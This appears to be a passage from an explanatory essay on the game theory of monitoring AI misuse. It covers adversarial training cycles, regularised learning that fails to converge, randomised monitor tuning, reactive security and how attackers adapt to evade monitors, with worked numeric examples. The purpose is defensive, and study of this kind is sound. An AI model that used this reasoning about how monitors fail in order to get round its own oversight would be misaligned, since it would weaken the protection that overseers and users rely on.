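In this game, each side in turn plays its best response to the other's latest choice, a pattern called alternating best response. Developers deliberately use a version of it in adversarial training, where they alter the training examples in whatever way hurts the current model most, fit the model to the altered examples, and repeat. *MAGIC* (2026) applies the idea to language models by training an attacker model and a defender model in alternation. Each defender update moves the defender towards a best response to the attacker's prompts.

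Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this procedure can fail to converge even for a simple linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an item by a weight, adds the results, and decides by whether the total is positive or negative. If the classifier is a monitor, each feature averages some value μ for attacks and −μ for innocent items, and the features vary independently of one another within each class. The adversary can move every feature of every item by up to a fixed amount, called the perturbation budget. A feature is robust if its average is further from zero than the budget, and non-robust otherwise.

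Suppose the adversary's budget lets it shift a feature by up to 0.5, and the feature averages 0.3 for attacks and −0.3 for innocent items. The monitor gives this feature a positive weight. The adversary then lowers it by 0.5 in attacks and raises it by 0.5 in innocent items, so the averages become −0.2 and 0.2, and the retrained monitor's weight turns negative. Next the adversary shifts the feature the other way from its original values, so attacks average 0.8 and the weight turns positive again after retraining. A feature that averages 0.9 for attacks would fall only to 0.4, so its weight would stay positive.

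Balcan and colleagues proved that this happens with every non-robust feature. Its weight is never positive twice in a row or negative twice in a row. The weights could still converge by shrinking towards zero as they flip, so ruling out convergence requires further conditions. The data must contain one robust feature, which gives the right answer only some of the time, and many weak non-robust features with bounded variance. Training must penalise large weights heavily enough, and the budget must be more than twice the average of each non-robust feature. Under these conditions, every retrained model puts a substantial share of its weight on non-robust features, so the weights keep flipping and never converge.

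The feature with an average of 0.3 therefore flips sign, but the non-convergence theorem does not cover it, because at a budget of 0.5 the theorem applies only to averages below 0.25. It would cover a feature that averages 0.2. The adversary would move that feature to −0.3, which is further from zero, so the disguised feature would give a clearer signal than the original, but in the wrong direction.

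### The equilibrium that training misses

Unlike the two-route game, this one has an equilibrium in which both sides make a fixed choice, and the classifier gives non-robust features no weight. In this equilibrium, the adversary moves the 0.3 feature by 0.3 instead of its full budget of 0.5, so the feature averages zero for both attacks and innocent items. The feature then doesn't help the monitor, and because the monitor gives it no weight, the adversary gains nothing by moving it differently. Balcan and colleagues also proved that every equilibrium of the game has this same classifier. Adversarial training doesn't reach an equilibrium because the simulated adversary always uses its whole budget, which pushes non-robust features past zero and creates a new signal for the next model to learn.

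The defender can find the robust classifier by anticipating the adversary. For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the most damaging disguise, so the defender can include that formula in the loss and minimise the loss once. This applies the idea behind Brückner and Scheffer's spam filter to a case where the defender knows the adversary's limits exactly. Neural networks have no such formula, and Balcan and colleagues leave that case open.

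They compared the two methods on artificial data with 2,000 weak features and one robust feature that was right 70% of the time. The adversary's budget was exactly twice the weak features' average, at the edge of what the theorem covers. The model from adversarial training classified every unaltered item correctly, but the adversary could defeat it on every item. The anticipating method got 70% right with or without the adversary, the accuracy that the robust feature alone allows.

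The difference also appeared on real images of handwritten zeros and ones. After ten rounds, about 80% of the anticipating method's classifications withstood the adversary, compared with 20% for adversarial training. Adversarial training became less robust the more completely the defender fitted the latest attacks in each round. With one small update per round, it was about as robust as the anticipating method, but its robust accuracy fell by around 10 percentage points with a second update and almost 20 with a third. Full retraining similarly overshot in the telltale-feature example, while moving halfway did not.

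Two of the model's assumptions fit deployed monitors badly. Attackers can disguise their own requests but not other people's. If only the attacks moved in the example, they would average −0.2 while innocent items stayed at −0.3. High values would still indicate an attack, and a monitor that could also adjust its cutoff would probably keep its positive weight. To reverse the signal, the budget would have to exceed the gap of 0.6 between the two classes, so the sign flip is harder to produce when only attackers adapt.

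The adversary in the model also alters items when it has no need to, whereas real attackers have little reason to disguise a request that would pass anyway. Balcan and colleagues point to earlier work by Pinot and others in which the adversary alters an item only if this changes the prediction. No equilibrium exists in that version when both sides make fixed choices. With a more realistic attacker, therefore, both the robust equilibrium and the cycle that fails to reach it may disappear.

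Some evidence suggests that alternating training can also make steady progress in practice. *CHASE* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender language model against each other for three rounds and tested the defender after each round on five attacks kept out of training. The average harmfulness score of the defender's replies fell from about 0.48 for the original model to 0.272, 0.162 and then 0.115. The attacker got past the defender more often as training went on, but the replies it obtained were less harmful. The shrinking improvements look like convergence. These scores would have revealed a monitor that flipped every round, but three rounds are too few to reveal a slower cycle. The test also used the same five attacks throughout, so it could not show whether the later defenders had become weaker against other attacks.

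### Cycles among cautious learners

Alternating best response is an extreme way to learn, since each side responds only to the other's last move. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, proved that a large family of more cautious learners also fails to settle down.

In regularised learning, each side keeps a running total of how well each of its options would have done so far. It then chooses a probability distribution over the options that favours those with high totals. A penalty called the regulariser stops it from putting all the probability on the option with the highest total. In the best-known version, multiplicative weights, the probability of each option is proportional to the exponential of its total. A defender's regret is its total loss minus the loss of the best single fixed choice in hindsight. When both sides adjust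 continuously, a learner's total regret never exceeds a fixed constant, whatever the opponent does.

The cycling result applies to zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, meaning one in which both sides use all their options with some probability. The two-route game qualifies if the defender can choose the tuning at random for each attack and the attacker cannot see the draw. Let x be the probability that the monitor is tuned to A, and y the share of attacks that use A. If both sides follow multiplicative weights in continuous time, the quantity

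x(1 − x) × y(1 − y)

never changes. At the equilibrium, where x and y are both one half, it equals 0.0625. If the defender starts at x = 0.8 and the attackers at y = 0.5, it equals 0.04, so play can never reach the equilibrium. Instead the attackers shift towards B, the defender follows them, the attackers drift back to A, and the defender follows again. Both x and y swing between 0.2 and 0.8 indefinitely. The expected loss swings between 0.38 and 0.52, with an average of 0.45.

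With more options the paths are more complicated, and the general result is Poincaré recurrence, which means that from almost every starting point, the system returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely many times. It may never repeat itself exactly, and the definition sets no limit on how long a return takes.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved recurrence in two steps. They first followed a cloud of starting points, described by the differences between the options' running totals. The cloud changes shape over time but keeps its volume, because the payoffs that drive one side's totals depend on the other side's mixture and not on its own. If play were converging, the cloud would shrink to a point, which its constant volume rules out. They then found a quantity that stays constant along every path, like the product above, and showed that it keeps the differences within bounds. Recurrence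 follows from a theorem that Henri Poincaré proved in 1890, which says that if a flow preserves volume and its paths stay bounded, almost all of them keep returning close to where they started.

If the equilibrium does not use some options, both sides gradually abandon them and cycle among the rest, so adding a third route that no sensible attacker would use does not stop the cycling between A and B. These learners can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium in which each side makes one fixed choice, for example because one monitor is best whatever attackers do. The theorem also allows the two sides to value the same success differently, provided that one side's gains are proportional to the other's losses, a condition that false alarms generally break.

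### Separate rounds and neural networks

Defenders retrain in separate rounds, and this can turn a cycle into an outward spiral. Suppose the attacker chooses a number a and the defender chooses a number m, and the attacker gains a × m at the defender's expense. At equilibrium, both numbers are zero. In each round, both sides move in the direction that would have helped them against the other's last number, so the attacker adds half of m to a and the defender subtracts half of a from m. Starting from a = 4 and m = 0, the pair moves to (4, −2), then (3, −4), then (1, −5.5). Its distance from the equilibrium grows by about 12% a round. In continuous time the path would be a circle, but each step here follows a straight line tangent to a circle, so it ends outside that circle.

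Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, showed that the spiral disappears if the two sides take turns, each responding to the other's newest number. Play then loops around the equilibrium without drifting away, provided the steps are not too large. A side that updates this way also has bounded regret however its opponent behaves. Turn-taking describes a defender and its attackers better than simultaneous moves do. But Bailey and colleagues count each strategy twice when they measure regret, once against the opponent's old strategy and once against the new one. A defender whose monitor stays in place for weeks while attackers respond within hours spends most of the time against the attackers' new strategies, as in the two-route game when s is small.

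When the two sides use multiplicative weights in separate rounds, play moves to extremes. According to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), learners who update this way from randomly drawn choices move away from a fully mixed equilibrium and almost always play close to one of their pure options, even though their average play over time approaches equilibrium. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes similar erratic movement near the extremes even without random draws. In the two-route game, the defender would tune the monitor almost entirely to one route for long stretches, leaving the other open for longer than one would expect from the average loss.

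Neural networks add another complication because the defender controls a network's behaviour only indirectly, by adjusting its parameters. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies games in which each side's parameters pass through a curved function before they enter a simple zero-sum game. When each side has two options, play from suitable starting points repeats exactly, and its average over time matches the equilibrium. With more options, play can be Poincaré recurrent, meaning that it keeps returning close to where it started. When the sides update in separate rounds, play with one common type of function cannot reach the equilibrium unless it starts there.

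In these non-convex games, both sides can also stop far from any equilibrium of the underlying game. This can happen when one side's function has a local peak or dip, where small changes in its parameters may have no effect on its behaviour. Flokas and colleagues constructed examples in which this happens from a whole region of starting points. A defender who saw a neural-network monitor stop changing could not tell from this alone whether the contest had reached an equilibrium or the training had got stuck. The functions in these examples are much simpler than a real monitor, so they show that these outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

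### Learning methods that do converge

Better learning methods can remove the cycles in zero-sum games with fixed payoffs, where extragradient and optimistic methods provably converge to equilibrium. In the extragradient method, both sides take a trial step, see which direction would be best from there, then go back and take the real step in that direction. Optimistic methods get a similar effect without the trial step by assuming that the opponent's latest change in behaviour will continue. Bailey and colleagues describe both methods as turning the step inwards, so that it cuts across the circle.

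For the game with a and m and steps of one half, the table shows how much the long-run change in distance from equilibrium depends on who uses the method.

| Who uses which method | Change in distance per round |
|---|---|
| Both sides take ordinary steps at the same time | grows 12% |
| Both sides take ordinary steps in turn | no lasting change |
| Both sides use extragradient | shrinks 10% |
| Both sides use an optimistic method | shrinks 29% |
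| Only the defender is optimistic, moves at the same time | grows 5% |
| Only the defender is optimistic, moves in turn | shrinks 13% |

A defender can therefore sometimes damp the cycle alone, but only if the attacker keeps learning in a predictable way. *Last Round Convergence and No-Instant Regret in Repeated Games with Asymmetric Information* (Dinh, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general method, by which a player who knows all the payoffs can bring play to equilibrium against an opponent who uses any of several standard no-regret algorithms, for which average regret goes to zero. To use it, a defender would need to know what attackers gain and to face attackers who learn by one of those algorithms. None of these guarantees covers an attacker who goes quiet for a month or copies a jailbreak from somebody else. Attackers who can switch routes faster than the defender can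 retune have a reason to keep the cycle going, since they gain more from it than they would at equilibrium.

Convergence can also be very slow. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) reports that one popular optimistic method can take arbitrarily long in unfavourable games, even with full information about the payoffs. Real attackers and defenders usually learn only from the results of what they tried. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proves that when each side sees only its own results, a guarantee on the strategies in use can improve no faster than the fourth root of the number of rounds, while a guarantee on their average can improve with the square root. Cutting the remaining gap to a tenth would take 10,000 times as many rounds in the first case and 100 times as many in the second. This is because as one side nears its equilibrium strategy,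 the other side's options become almost equally good, so the results reveal little about which is better.

*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) recovers the faster convergence rate for players who also see their opponent's actions. One of its examples is a defender who observes which targets an attacker probes. But the result requires both players to run the same algorithm, and a defender doesn't see undetected attacks.

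Changing payoffs can also prevent convergence. *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games* (2023) includes simulations with time-varying payoffs in which extragradient converges but an optimistic method with the same step size diverges.

These methods are most useful in the laboratory, where a developer trains both the attacker and the monitor and can make both follow the rules. The resulting equilibrium would be against a simulated attacker, so its value in deployment would depend on how closely real attackers resemble the simulated one.

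### Keeping old attacks

Another objection is that few defenders train only on the latest attacks. They usually add new examples to an existing collection. In Balcan and colleagues' game, the 0.3 feature averages −0.2 for attacks in one of two successive rounds and 0.8 in the other. The overall average is 0.3, so a monitor trained on both rounds would keep a positive weight on the feature instead of flipping it.

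In the two-route game, a longer memory does not help the defender by itself. A defender who tunes the monitor to whichever route has had more attacks in total still has to choose one, and an attacker who sees the choice takes the other route and gains 0.8. The cycle would end if one monitor could cover both routes, but the game assumes that it can't. To do so, a real monitor would have to learn to block new attacks without losing accuracy on old ones or blocking many more legitimate users.

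## Stability through averaging and randomisation

In the two-route game, where an attack succeeds with probability 0.1 on the tuned route and 0.8 on the other, a defender who always retunes to the last attack loses 0.8 each time. Suppose the defender instead tosses a hidden coin before each attack and tunes the monitor accordingly. Whichever route attackers take, they now succeed with probability

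½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.45.

The monitor is no better than before, but the coin toss prevents nearly half of the successful attacks.

No other odds protect the defender as well as a coin toss. If the defender tunes to A with probability x, an attack on A succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.7x and an attack on B with probability 0.1 + 0.7x. At x = 0.6, these probabilities are 0.38 and 0.52, so attackers who know the odds use B. The higher of the two is lowest when they are equal, at x = 0.5, so the coin toss is the commitment solution. It is also the defender's strategy in the Nash equilibrium, where attackers split evenly between the routes too.

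The defender can therefore publish the odds but must hide the result of each toss, because an attacker who learns the result in time will again succeed 80% of the time.

The best odds also depend on how much attackers gain from each success. If a success on B were worth 2 instead of 1, the defender should tune to A only two times in seven, and would lose an average of 0.6 per attack. A defender who kept using a fair coin would lose 0.9.

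### Repeated tries

The 0.45 chance of success is for a single attempt. An attacker who can make three independent attempts without penalty succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.55³, or about 0.83, and with ten attempts success is almost certain. Randomising therefore works only if the attacker loses something by failing. If a success is worth 1 and a failure loses c, an attempt gains 0.45 − 0.55c on average, which is negative once c exceeds about 0.82. Losing a paid account with a verified identity might be that large a loss, but losing a free account probably would not be.

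In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) make this a general objection to random defences. If a classifier judges an input correctly with probability p each time, with new randomness on each attempt, it is right N times in a row with probability p to the power N. A classifier without randomness gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the input doesn't help the attacker. They tested a defence for image classifiers that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Against an attacker who kept resubmitting the same image, it was less accurate at every setting than a version that reused the same noise. Their argument applies where attempts are cheap and carry no risk, which describes a free chatbot better than an intrusion that could expose the attacker.

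A defender can keep some of the randomness by making one random draw per input and reusing it whenever that input is repeated. *ADS-C* (2026), a method that makes a classifier harder to copy from its outputs, does this with a fixed seed, so sending the same input again reveals nothing new. But this also makes its errors permanent. If a monitor worked this way, a request that got through once would keep getting through until the next update.

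Keeping one randomly drawn tuning per account helps against attackers who repeat the same request, but it hurts against attackers who change the request. Suppose that in the two-route game, an attacker who fails on one route tries the other. If the outcomes of the two attempts are independent given the tuning, the attacker succeeds within two tries 82% of the time when the tuning is fixed, compared with 70% when the defender draws a new one for each attempt.

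### Which monitors to mix

A real defender has far more than two monitors to choose from. If requests come in 20 types and a monitor can flag any combination of them, there are over a million possible monitors. Dritsoula and colleagues study a game in which attackers keep their reward even when caught but receive a fixed penalty for being detected. They proved that the defender can do as well at equilibrium by randomising only among monitors that flag every request worth at least a certain amount to the attacker as by using all possible monitors. With 20 types of request, there are at most 21 such monitors.

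Suppose there are three types of request, worth 10, 20 and 30 to an attacker, and detection costs the attacker 40. For a suitable cost of false alarms, the defender's equilibrium mixture is:

| What the monitor flags | How often the defender uses it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Only requests worth 30 | 25% |
| Requests worth 20 or 30 | 25% |

The monitor then never detects the least rewarding type, and detects the other two 25% and 50% of the time. Each type leaves the attacker with 10 after the expected penalty for detection, so the attacker has no reason to prefer one. In general, the weight on most of the cutoffs in use equals the increase in reward at that cutoff divided by the penalty for detection.

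Attackers also randomise at equilibrium. Among the types of request that the monitor flags some of the time, they choose in essentially the same proportions as innocent users. If innocent users make the requests worth 20 three times as often as those worth 30, so do attackers, so the choice between these two types gives no evidence of who is attacking.

The defender chooses randomly among cutoffs, weighted to maximise its worst-case payoff against any attacker, so the guarantee holds even if attackers play badly. It does not hold if the assumed rewards are wrong, because the cutoffs and their weights are calculated from those rewards. Dritsoula and colleagues also exclude spam filtering from the game, because a spammer earns nothing from a blocked message. A monitor that blocks a model's answer before the user sees it falls outside the game for the same reason, but one that reviews conversations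 afterwards fits better.

### Learning the odds from attacks

A defender can also learn suitable odds from the attacks themselves. In the two-route game, multiplicative weights does this as follows.

1. Give each tuning a weight of 1.
2. Before each attack, draw a tuning with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the attack, work out what each tuning would have lost against it, including the one not in use.
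4. Multiply each tuning's weight by β raised to the power of that loss, where β is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and return to step 2.

Suppose β = 0.5 and the first attack uses A. Tuning to A would have lost 0.1, so its weight falls to 0.93. Tuning to B would have lost 0.8, so its weight falls to 0.57. The chance of tuning to A rises from 50% to 62%. Attackers who know this now use B, which makes the two weights equal again. The chance of tuning to A keeps alternating between 50% and 62%, and the expected loss between 0.45 and 0.53, averaging about 0.49.

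A β closer to 1 makes the adjustments smaller. At 0.9, the odds move only between 50% and 52%, and the average loss is 0.456. But the defender also learns more slowly. If attackers used only B, it would take 5 attacks with β at 0.5, and 30 with β at 0.9, before the defender was tuning to B at least 90% of the time.

Regret measures how much more a defender loses than the best fixed choice in hindsight would have lost. Because the attacks alternate between routes, either tuning would have been the best fixed choice, with an average loss of 0.45. The average regret is therefore about 0.04 with β at 0.5 and 0.006 with β at 0.9. For the defender who always retunes to the last attack, average regret is 0.35 and never falls.

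The defender brings average regret to zero by moving β towards 1 as the number of rounds grows. Total regret then rises roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so playing a hundred times as many rounds cuts average regret to about a tenth. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* found that regret grew at about this rate in a simulation with ten options on each side.

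### Why the average settles when play does not

In a zero-sum game, low regret limits a defender's losses. For any mix of routes attackers have used, at least one fixed tuning would have lost no more than 0.45 per attack. The defender's average loss per attack is therefore at most 0.45 plus their average regret, even if attackers behave irrationally or know the odds in every round.

The same reasoning applies to the attackers. Against any mix of tunings, some route succeeds at least 45% of the time, so the attackers gain at least 0.45 minus their regret. If both sides have low regret, the average loss must be close to 0.45, and each side's choices, averaged over time, come close to a Nash equilibrium.

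Bounded regret does not determine what either side does on a particular day. In the cycles that Mertikopoulos and colleagues analysed, both sides can have bounded regret while the defender's odds swing between 20% and 80% forever. A defender could stop the swings by recording past odds and using their average, which is close to the equilibrium, instead of the latest odds.

Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) showed in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* that when a game's payoffs vary in a regular cycle, play averaged over time may not approach equilibrium, even if the equilibrium stays the same.

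### Stable mixtures for any response

False alarms make most contests over a monitor non-zero-sum. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves a stability result that requires neither a zero-sum game nor any limit on how strongly people react. The defender runs a no-regret algorithm, which deploys a monitor at each step, observes the resulting data, and updates. After T steps, the defender keeps all T monitors and gives each an equal chance of use. This mixture is stable up to an error of at most the average regret, which goes to zero as T grows.

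The proof has two parts. The first is a regret bound on the data that actually arrived, which holds however attackers respond, even if they choose each loss after seeing the monitor. The second deals with sampling error, the difference between the data that arrived and the data each monitor would produce on average. Because the defender fixes each monitor before its data arrive, these errors average zero and do not build up in one direction.

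Online gradient descent makes a small correction after each observation. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped or flat), the error after T observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. If the loss is strongly convex, the error shrinks almost as fast as 1/T. A stable mixture of monitors exists even when no single monitor is stable, and the defender can find the mixture efficiently in cases where finding a single stable monitor is PPAD-hard.

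In the threshold example, where attackers abandon a type of request once the monitor's estimate reaches one half, retraining on only the latest data makes the estimate alternate between 0 and 1. If the defender instead fits each estimate to all the data so far, the estimates are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on. They settle at one half, the best value available.

Keeping old data works here because the squared loss is strongly convex, and fitting to the whole history is itself a no-regret algorithm for strongly convex losses. Keeping old data does not help in the two-route game if the defender has to choose A or B outright.

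In Farina and Perdomo's theorem, attackers respond to the monitor that the defender has drawn, not to the mixture. If attackers in the two-route game can see the draw, a mixture of "tuned to A" and "tuned to B" loses 0.8. Either fixed tuning would have lost only 0.45 on the same attacks, so the mixture is not stable. To apply the theorem, the defender has to treat the odds of drawing each tuning as the monitor's parameter and hide each draw. Attackers then respond to the odds, and the stable value is one half.

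### What the guarantee compares

The theorem compares the mixture's average loss on the data that results from deploying its monitors with the lowest loss that any single monitor would have had on the same data. This comparison leaves out what attackers would have done if that single monitor had been in use.

The mixture can therefore be stable even when a much better monitor is available. Suppose the defender in the two-route game has a third option, C, which lets 90% of attacks through but reliably identifies the attackers, so that the defender can close their accounts. If the defender used C, nine in ten attackers would give up. The coin toss lets 45 of every 100 attacks succeed, whereas C would reduce those 100 attacks to ten and let nine succeed. But C would have let through 90 of every 100 attacks recorded under the coin toss, so a defender who judges monitors by recorded attacks would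 consider it the worst option and keep the coin toss.

Farina and Perdomo cite earlier constructions, including the one by Miller and colleagues, in which a stable solution has the highest possible loss. They leave open which conditions would make stable solutions good. Like a single stable monitor, a stable mixture can miss most attacks because nothing better is available.

The theorem extends to attackers with long memories. Earlier results on retraining assumed that a given monitor always leads to the same data, which is false if attackers pass on what they learned from earlier monitors. Farina and Perdomo let the data depend on the whole history of deployed monitors and proved that no single monitor would have done appreciably better on that data than the deployed monitors did. This guarantee covers only past performance, and attackers could respond in new ways if the defender then froze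 the mixture.

A similar result holds for several defenders, such as companies whose users can move between their services. If each runs a no-regret algorithm on its own data, the joint record is stable for all of them, however many there are.

### The number of deployments

Farina and Perdomo's rates are for convex losses, and a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. A defender could avoid this problem by training a few networks and learning only the probability of using each one, because the average loss is linear, and therefore convex, in those probabilities.

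Each step also requires a new deployment, and because the error shrinks with the square root of T, reaching a small error takes many deployments. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo point out that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy only a few dozen models a year. They introduce an algorithm that repeatedly cuts away part of the space of possible solutions. For d parameters and an error of ε, it needs about d × log(1/ε) deployments. They prove that in the worst case no method can do much better when the required error is small.

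For the odds over ten monitors, d is 9. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, an error of 0.01 then takes about 40 deployments, or most of a year at one a week, compared with 10,000 deployments for the earlier method. The formula gives no such reduction for a defender who wants to adjust a million parameters directly.

The paper also shows that randomising is unnecessary if the loss is strongly convex and ρ, the response strength that determines whether retraining converges, is at most 1. The defender can then average the parameters of all the monitors in the mixture and deploy the result as a single stable monitor. This requires a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture, which the new algorithm produces. Averaging works even when ρ is exactly 1. In the telltale-feature example, ordinary retraining would then alternate between weights of 0 and 1, while the stable weight is one half.

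### Retraining on every attack so far

Developers can also accumulate attacks in the laboratory. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) analyses the kind of loop that Vorobeychik later described at the National Academies workshop. The defender keeps retraining on simulated evasions, keeping every one, until the simulated attacker produces nothing new. The loop must eventually stop if the number of possible attacks is finite, and in the paper's experiments it took between 5 and 20 rounds.

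When the procedure stops, the training data already contain the simulated attacker's response to the final classifier. The classifier's loss under that attack therefore cannot exceed its total training loss, which gives the defender an upper limit on the damage to the training examples. Removing old attacks, or giving them less weight to restore the balance between malicious and innocent examples, removes this guarantee.

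The limit may be high. In the two-route game, the loop would stop once the data contained an attack on each route. A monitor tuned to A would then have a training loss of 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, and still a loss of 0.8 against an attacker who used B. The loop ends with little loss only if one classifier can handle all the accumulated attacks.

Li and colleagues found that a single classifier could often withstand attacks if it was retrained. On emails described by 30 features, retraining did nearly as well as a method that computes the best defence directly, but that method could not handle many more features. With 2,000 features, retrained classifiers stayed accurate under simulated attacks that made ordinary ones much less accurate, and they were never significantly worse than ordinary ones when there was no attack.

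They also used data from an experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. Retraining the filter against a model of their behaviour made it more robust to their actual attempts. The people were much weaker attackers than the simulated ones, which suggests simulations can overstate the risk from unaided humans. But real attackers may also find evasions that the simulation misses, and the guarantee does not cover those. A language model can receive so many different requests that the loop might never run out of new attacks.

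### Reactive security

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) applies multiplicative weights to a company that learns about its weaknesses only when someone attacks them. The paper proves that this reactive approach can do almost as well as the best fixed defence, provided the defender does not overreact to the latest attack. Security professionals tend to regard the approach as inferior to finding weaknesses in advance.

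The model represents the system as an attack graph. Each point is a state, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step from one state to another. Attackers choose a path and collect a reward at each point they reach. The defender divides a budget, B, among the edges. Money spent on an edge raises the attacker's cost of using it, but by less if the edge has a large attack surface, meaning it is hard to defend.

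In one example, attackers pass through a web server to reach a more valuable database. If the defender spends everything on the database, attackers can take the web server for free, so the return on attack (total gains divided by total costs) is unlimited. Spending everything on the web server gives a return of 5. Splitting the spending equally is best and reduces the return to 1.

The reactive defender starts with no knowledge of the graph. In each round, attackers see the current allocation and choose a path, which the defender learns afterwards. The defender gives each edge attackers have used so far a weight that grows exponentially with the number of attacks on it, adjusted for its attack surface. It then divides the budget in proportion to these weights. Suppose the defender has seen ten attacks, seven on one edge and three on another, and both edges have an attack surface of 1. The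 rule puts 77% of the budget on the first edge. A defender who followed only the last attack would put the whole budget on the edge used in that attack.

This defender does not need to hide a random draw, because it actually divides its budget among the edges. Attackers who can see the division still have to spend resources on every attempt, except on edges that nobody has attacked before.

For T rounds and |E| edges, Barth and colleagues proved that the attackers' average profit exceeds their profit against the best fixed allocation by at most

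B × √(log|E| / 2T),

plus a smaller term that shrinks in proportion to T. With 100 edges and a budget of 1, the main term is about 0.15 after 100 rounds and 0.05 after 1,000. If every edge has an attack surface of 1, the smaller term adds 0.06 and then 0.006.

This bound is more useful when attacks are concentrated on a few edges. If attackers always use the same edge, the best fixed allocation spends the whole budget there and costs them 1 per attack, so a shortfall of 0.05 is minor. If they spread their attacks evenly over 100 edges, the best fixed allocation costs them only 0.01 per attack. The shortfall of 0.05 is larger than that, so the bound is almost uninformative.

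Barth and colleagues proved a similar result for the return on attack. If the game lasts long enough, this return comes within any chosen percentage of the return against the best fixed defence, but the proof can require a very long game. With 100 edges, only one of them leading out of the starting point, and an attack surface of 1, the proof guarantees a return within a factor of two after about 1,600 rounds and within 10% after about 47,000. A defender who reallocated the budget once a day would need more than four years to reach the factor-of-two guarantee and about 129 years to reach the 10% guarantee. The algorithm may do better in practice than the proof guarantees.

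Some shortfall against the best fixed defence is unavoidable. If attackers choose between two edges at random, no reactive defender can have more than half its budget on the attacked edge on average. But after 100 attacks, one edge will typically have been attacked about eight more times than the other, and a defender who had known which one could have averaged 54%. Even matching the best fixed defence may still leave attacks profitable. If the return on attack against that defence is 3, the return against the reactive defender ends up close to 3, so attackers still profit.

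### Which kinds of AI misuse fit

Barth and colleagues' result requires that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender can move the budget without penalty, and that the defender sees how each attack worked.

Spam, advertising fraud and mass-produced scams fit the first premise well, because the harm comes from volume and the defender can learn from early attacks. Help with a biological weapon does not fit it. Barth and colleagues say reactive defence is unsuitable for catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no next round in which to use the lesson. The bound also limits only the average excess, while the total keeps growing. An average excess of 0.15 over 100 rounds adds up to 15, and 0.05 over 1,000 rounds adds up to about 50. A defender can accept those totals if they count fraudulent clicks.

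Budgets for AI monitoring are only partly movable. A company can quickly change a monitor's cutoff or send general reviewers to a different queue, but a specialist in pathogens cannot easily take over fraud cases, and Anthropic has found that a retrained classifier can take days to reach production. Even where resources can be moved, moving them may be unacceptable. The algorithm takes money from edges that nobody is attacking, so a monitor for weapons requests would lose its funding during a year without attacks.

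Barth and colleagues also assume that defensive spending raises attackers' costs gradually. They chose this to represent a manager's view of many small fixes added together, and they say that a single patch is better described as a step, with no effect until it is complete and a large effect afterwards. Blocking one universal jailbreak is such a step. The gradual assumption fits a company's overall spending on account checks, review and testing better than it fits a single classifier update.

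The defender has to see each attack, which is easier in intrusion detection, where investigators can often reconstruct the attacker's path from logs. Misuse by signed-in customers leaves a complete record of requests, but somebody has to recognise the harmful ones. A defender who never recognises a certain kind of misuse gives it no weight, and the regret calculated from known attacks can be close to zero while that misuse continues.

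## When attackers' payoffs change over time

In the settings covered so far, attackers could change their actions from one round to the next, but their payoff from a successful attack mostly stayed the same. With deployed AI systems, that payoff often changes. A new model, a cheaper tool or a competitor's release can change it within a day, and the best monitor may change as a result.

### Where the theory needs fixed payoffs

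In the theory of retraining, Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that arrive under monitor θ. D(θ) doesn't depend on time, so the same monitor must always receive the same data. But the data also depend on attackers' payoffs, which D(θ) leaves out, because attackers put more effort into a disguise when success is worth more. If payoffs change, the same monitor receives different data, so the response map must also depend on time, written D_t(θ).

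A change in payoffs can even stop retraining from settling. In Perdomo and colleagues' loan simulation, halving the penalty for altering one's features doubled the sensitivity. Doubling the gain has the same effect, since applicants weigh the gain against the penalty. Suppose ρ is 0.6 in the telltale-feature example and the monitor has settled at its stable weight of 0.625. If the value of a success doubles and ρ rises to 1.2, the next four rounds of retraining give weights of 0.25, 0.70, 0.16 and 0.81, each further than the last from the new stable weight of 0.45.

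The assumption is more explicit in the equilibrium results, which use the same payoff table in every round. The table lists what each side gets for every combination of choices. In the two-route game, an attack succeeds with probability 0.1 on the tuned route and 0.8 on the other. Both the coin toss and its average loss of 0.45 come from a table in which every success is worth 1.

Regret bounds need neither assumption, because their proofs do not depend on where the losses came from. Attackers can change their routes, numbers or aims in any order, as long as the losses stay within a known range. Doubling that range doubles the bound. But regret is measured against the best single fixed choice, which may itself be poor when payoffs change.

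### Re-pricing the two-route game

Suppose a success on route A now gains attackers 2 and loses the defender 2, while a success on route B is still worth 1. The defender then loses 0.9 per attack with a fair coin and 0.6 with the best odds, the same as in the earlier case where B was worth 2.

If the defender tunes to A with probability x, an attack on A gains 2 × (0.8 − 0.7x) on average, and an attack on B gains 0.1 + 0.7x. The defender does best when the two are equal, at x = 5/7. Even then, the defender loses 0.6 on average, compared with 0.45 in the original game.

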